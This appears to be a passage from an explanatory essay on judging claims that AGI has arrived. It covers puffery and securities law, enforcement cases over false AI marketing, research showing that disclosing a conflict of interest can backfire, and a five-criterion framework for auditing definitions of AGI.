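Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague praise, which they call puffery, on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on a company calling its product "world-class". "AGI has arrived", with no definition attached, might well count as puffery. A company that claimed its model had matched the median adult on ten named abilities would be easier to sue if that were false. The law therefore gives executives a reason to make the less informative claim.

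Phrasing a claim as an opinion also gives some legal protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements in a share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. The company can still be liable if leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion makes it misleading. Brockman gave his view of AGI as a personal opinion, though he may simply have been speaking naturally.

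A 1995 US law shields public companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the companies include meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the prediction was false. The law could protect a forecast of AGI by 2028, but not a claim that AGI exists today. It excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic can't use it for the forecasts in its October filing. Courts may still excuse forecasts that come with specific warnings, which may be one reason the filing is long.

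US agencies have punished false claims about AI, mostly where someone could check what the product did:

- **Delphia and Global Predictions**, two investment advisers, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 in 2024 over false claims about their use of AI.
- **DoNotPay** sold what it called a robot lawyer. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, complained that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.
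- **Presto Automation** sold AI that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found in 2025 that the company had misled investors about how often humans had to step in.
- **Nate**, a shopping app, raised more than $40 million. In 2025 prosecutors charged its founder with fraud, alleging that workers overseas completed purchases that he had told investors were automated.

The DoNotPay case is the closest to a dispute about AGI, because it concerned a claim that software could match a person. But the claim covered only one profession, and the company had no test results. OpenAI has plenty of test results for Astra, and the dispute is about whether they show that Astra is AGI.

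More lawsuits may follow as companies write more about AI. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) found that by 2024 every industry in the S&P 500 had AI-related disclosures in its annual reports, increasingly among the risk factors. Lawsuits should make companies' statements about what AI can do more reliable, but they will do little for claims that AGI has arrived, because a judge can't settle what "AGI" means.

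### When disclosure makes advice worse

A milder remedy is to let interested people speak but require them to disclose their interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely helped them. The researchers paid some advisers more when the student's guess was accurate and others more when it was high.

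Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the students didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Students who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than when they weren't told.

Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, supports the second explanation. People in that research judged biased advice to be more acceptable once the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

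In the invented example, if disclosure raised the seller's rate of false claims from 60% to 80%, a well-informed listener would give the claim a 33% chance of being true instead of 39%. A listener who knew about the conflict but still assumed 60% would stay at 39%, which is too high. Judging a jar of coins is much simpler than judging whether AGI has arrived, though, and Nvidia's interest in selling chips was never a secret, so disclosing it again would probably change little.

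In later experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. Someone reading Huang's post at home feels little of this pressure, but a client meeting with an analyst might feel it.

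Even experts may not use information about conflicts of interest. In a study by Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), randomly chosen reviewers at a medical journal saw authors' conflict-of-interest statements. They rated the papers about the same as reviewers who hadn't seen the statements.

Disclosure works better when people can avoid conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and many chose not to when they would have to disclose it. An evaluator can refuse payment from the company it assesses, as METR does for its risk assessments, but Huang can't avoid a conflict while he runs a company that sells AI chips.

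People also often fail to disclose their interests. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers about social media in leading scientific journals. In 49% of them, an author had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journals' policies covered, but readers could identify such ties from only 20% of the papers. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties of this kind. Many of the ties were past collaborations rather than payments, and a tie doesn't make a paper wrong. But if researchers disclose this little where journals have rules, AI experts may disclose even less on podcasts, which usually have none.

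### Auditing the definition

Someone could also fix the definition before anyone claims to have met it, and give the verdict to an outsider. Aguilera Briones proposed a framework in 2026 for judging whether a definition of AGI is fit for this purpose. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testability:** could competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
- **Generality:** does the definition fix a broad range of abilities in advance, or require a system to cope with conditions it hasn't prepared for?
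- **Autonomy:** does it say whether a system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts?
- **Comparison:** does it say exactly which people, or what other standard, the system must match?
- **Stability:** does the same rule give comparable results over time?

Here are the ratings, and whether the paper's sample claim holds under each definition. The claim is that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

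| Type of definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the sample claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Doing most valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without data on labour |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" AGI |
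| Matching an educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning new skills efficiently (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

Aguilera Briones also considers the view that AGI has no useful single definition, which gives no verdict. The framework doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the reasons for disagreement.

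The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the sample claim sound strong. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison but require a match across all ten abilities. A speaker can borrow the comparison, which sounds demanding, and count only the tasks that AI does well. Aguilera Briones concludes that the claim may be true, but that nobody can judge it publicly until the speaker says which tasks count, which adults are the comparison, and who decides. A supporter could reply that the stricter definitions are too demanding for a system that already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do. That is a reasonable argument for the looser definition, but the speaker has to make it openly.

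Separately from the ratings, the framework includes an audit of the people behind a definition: who wrote it, who profits from the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. The answers are not treated as evidence of bad motives. Forrester, for instance, wrote the definition it graded Astra against and sells advice about the result. Under OpenAI and Microsoft's plan for an expert panel, outsiders would have been partly responsible for certification, but the public would not have been told what the panel was certifying.

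The answers help a listener estimate how often the speaker would make the claim if it were false, which is the figure that matters most in the likelihood ratio. In the invented example, suppose a fixed definition and an independent test cut that rate for the seller from 60% to 10%. The same announcement would then raise the listener's confidence in the claim from 30% to 79%, although the seller would be just as eager to make it. Outside testers would need enough access to test the system properly and the right to publish unfavorable results, which their agreements with AI companies don't always give them.

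The framework is untested, and no institution has adopted it. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether other people would give the same ratings. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The "no" under Chollet's definition rests partly on a 2025 competition in which the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but leading models now score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, at least under favourable settings, so that row would need rescoring.

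Aguilera Briones also has a stake, and acknowledges it. Aguilera Briones argues that countries that import AI need the capacity to challenge definitions written elsewhere, and would benefit professionally if that idea gained wider acceptance. Independent raters could test the framework fairly easily by scoring the same definitions without seeing the published ratings. They should include people who think AGI has arrived and people who don't, because a framework meant to settle arguments between the two groups isn't much use if each group scores the definitions differently.
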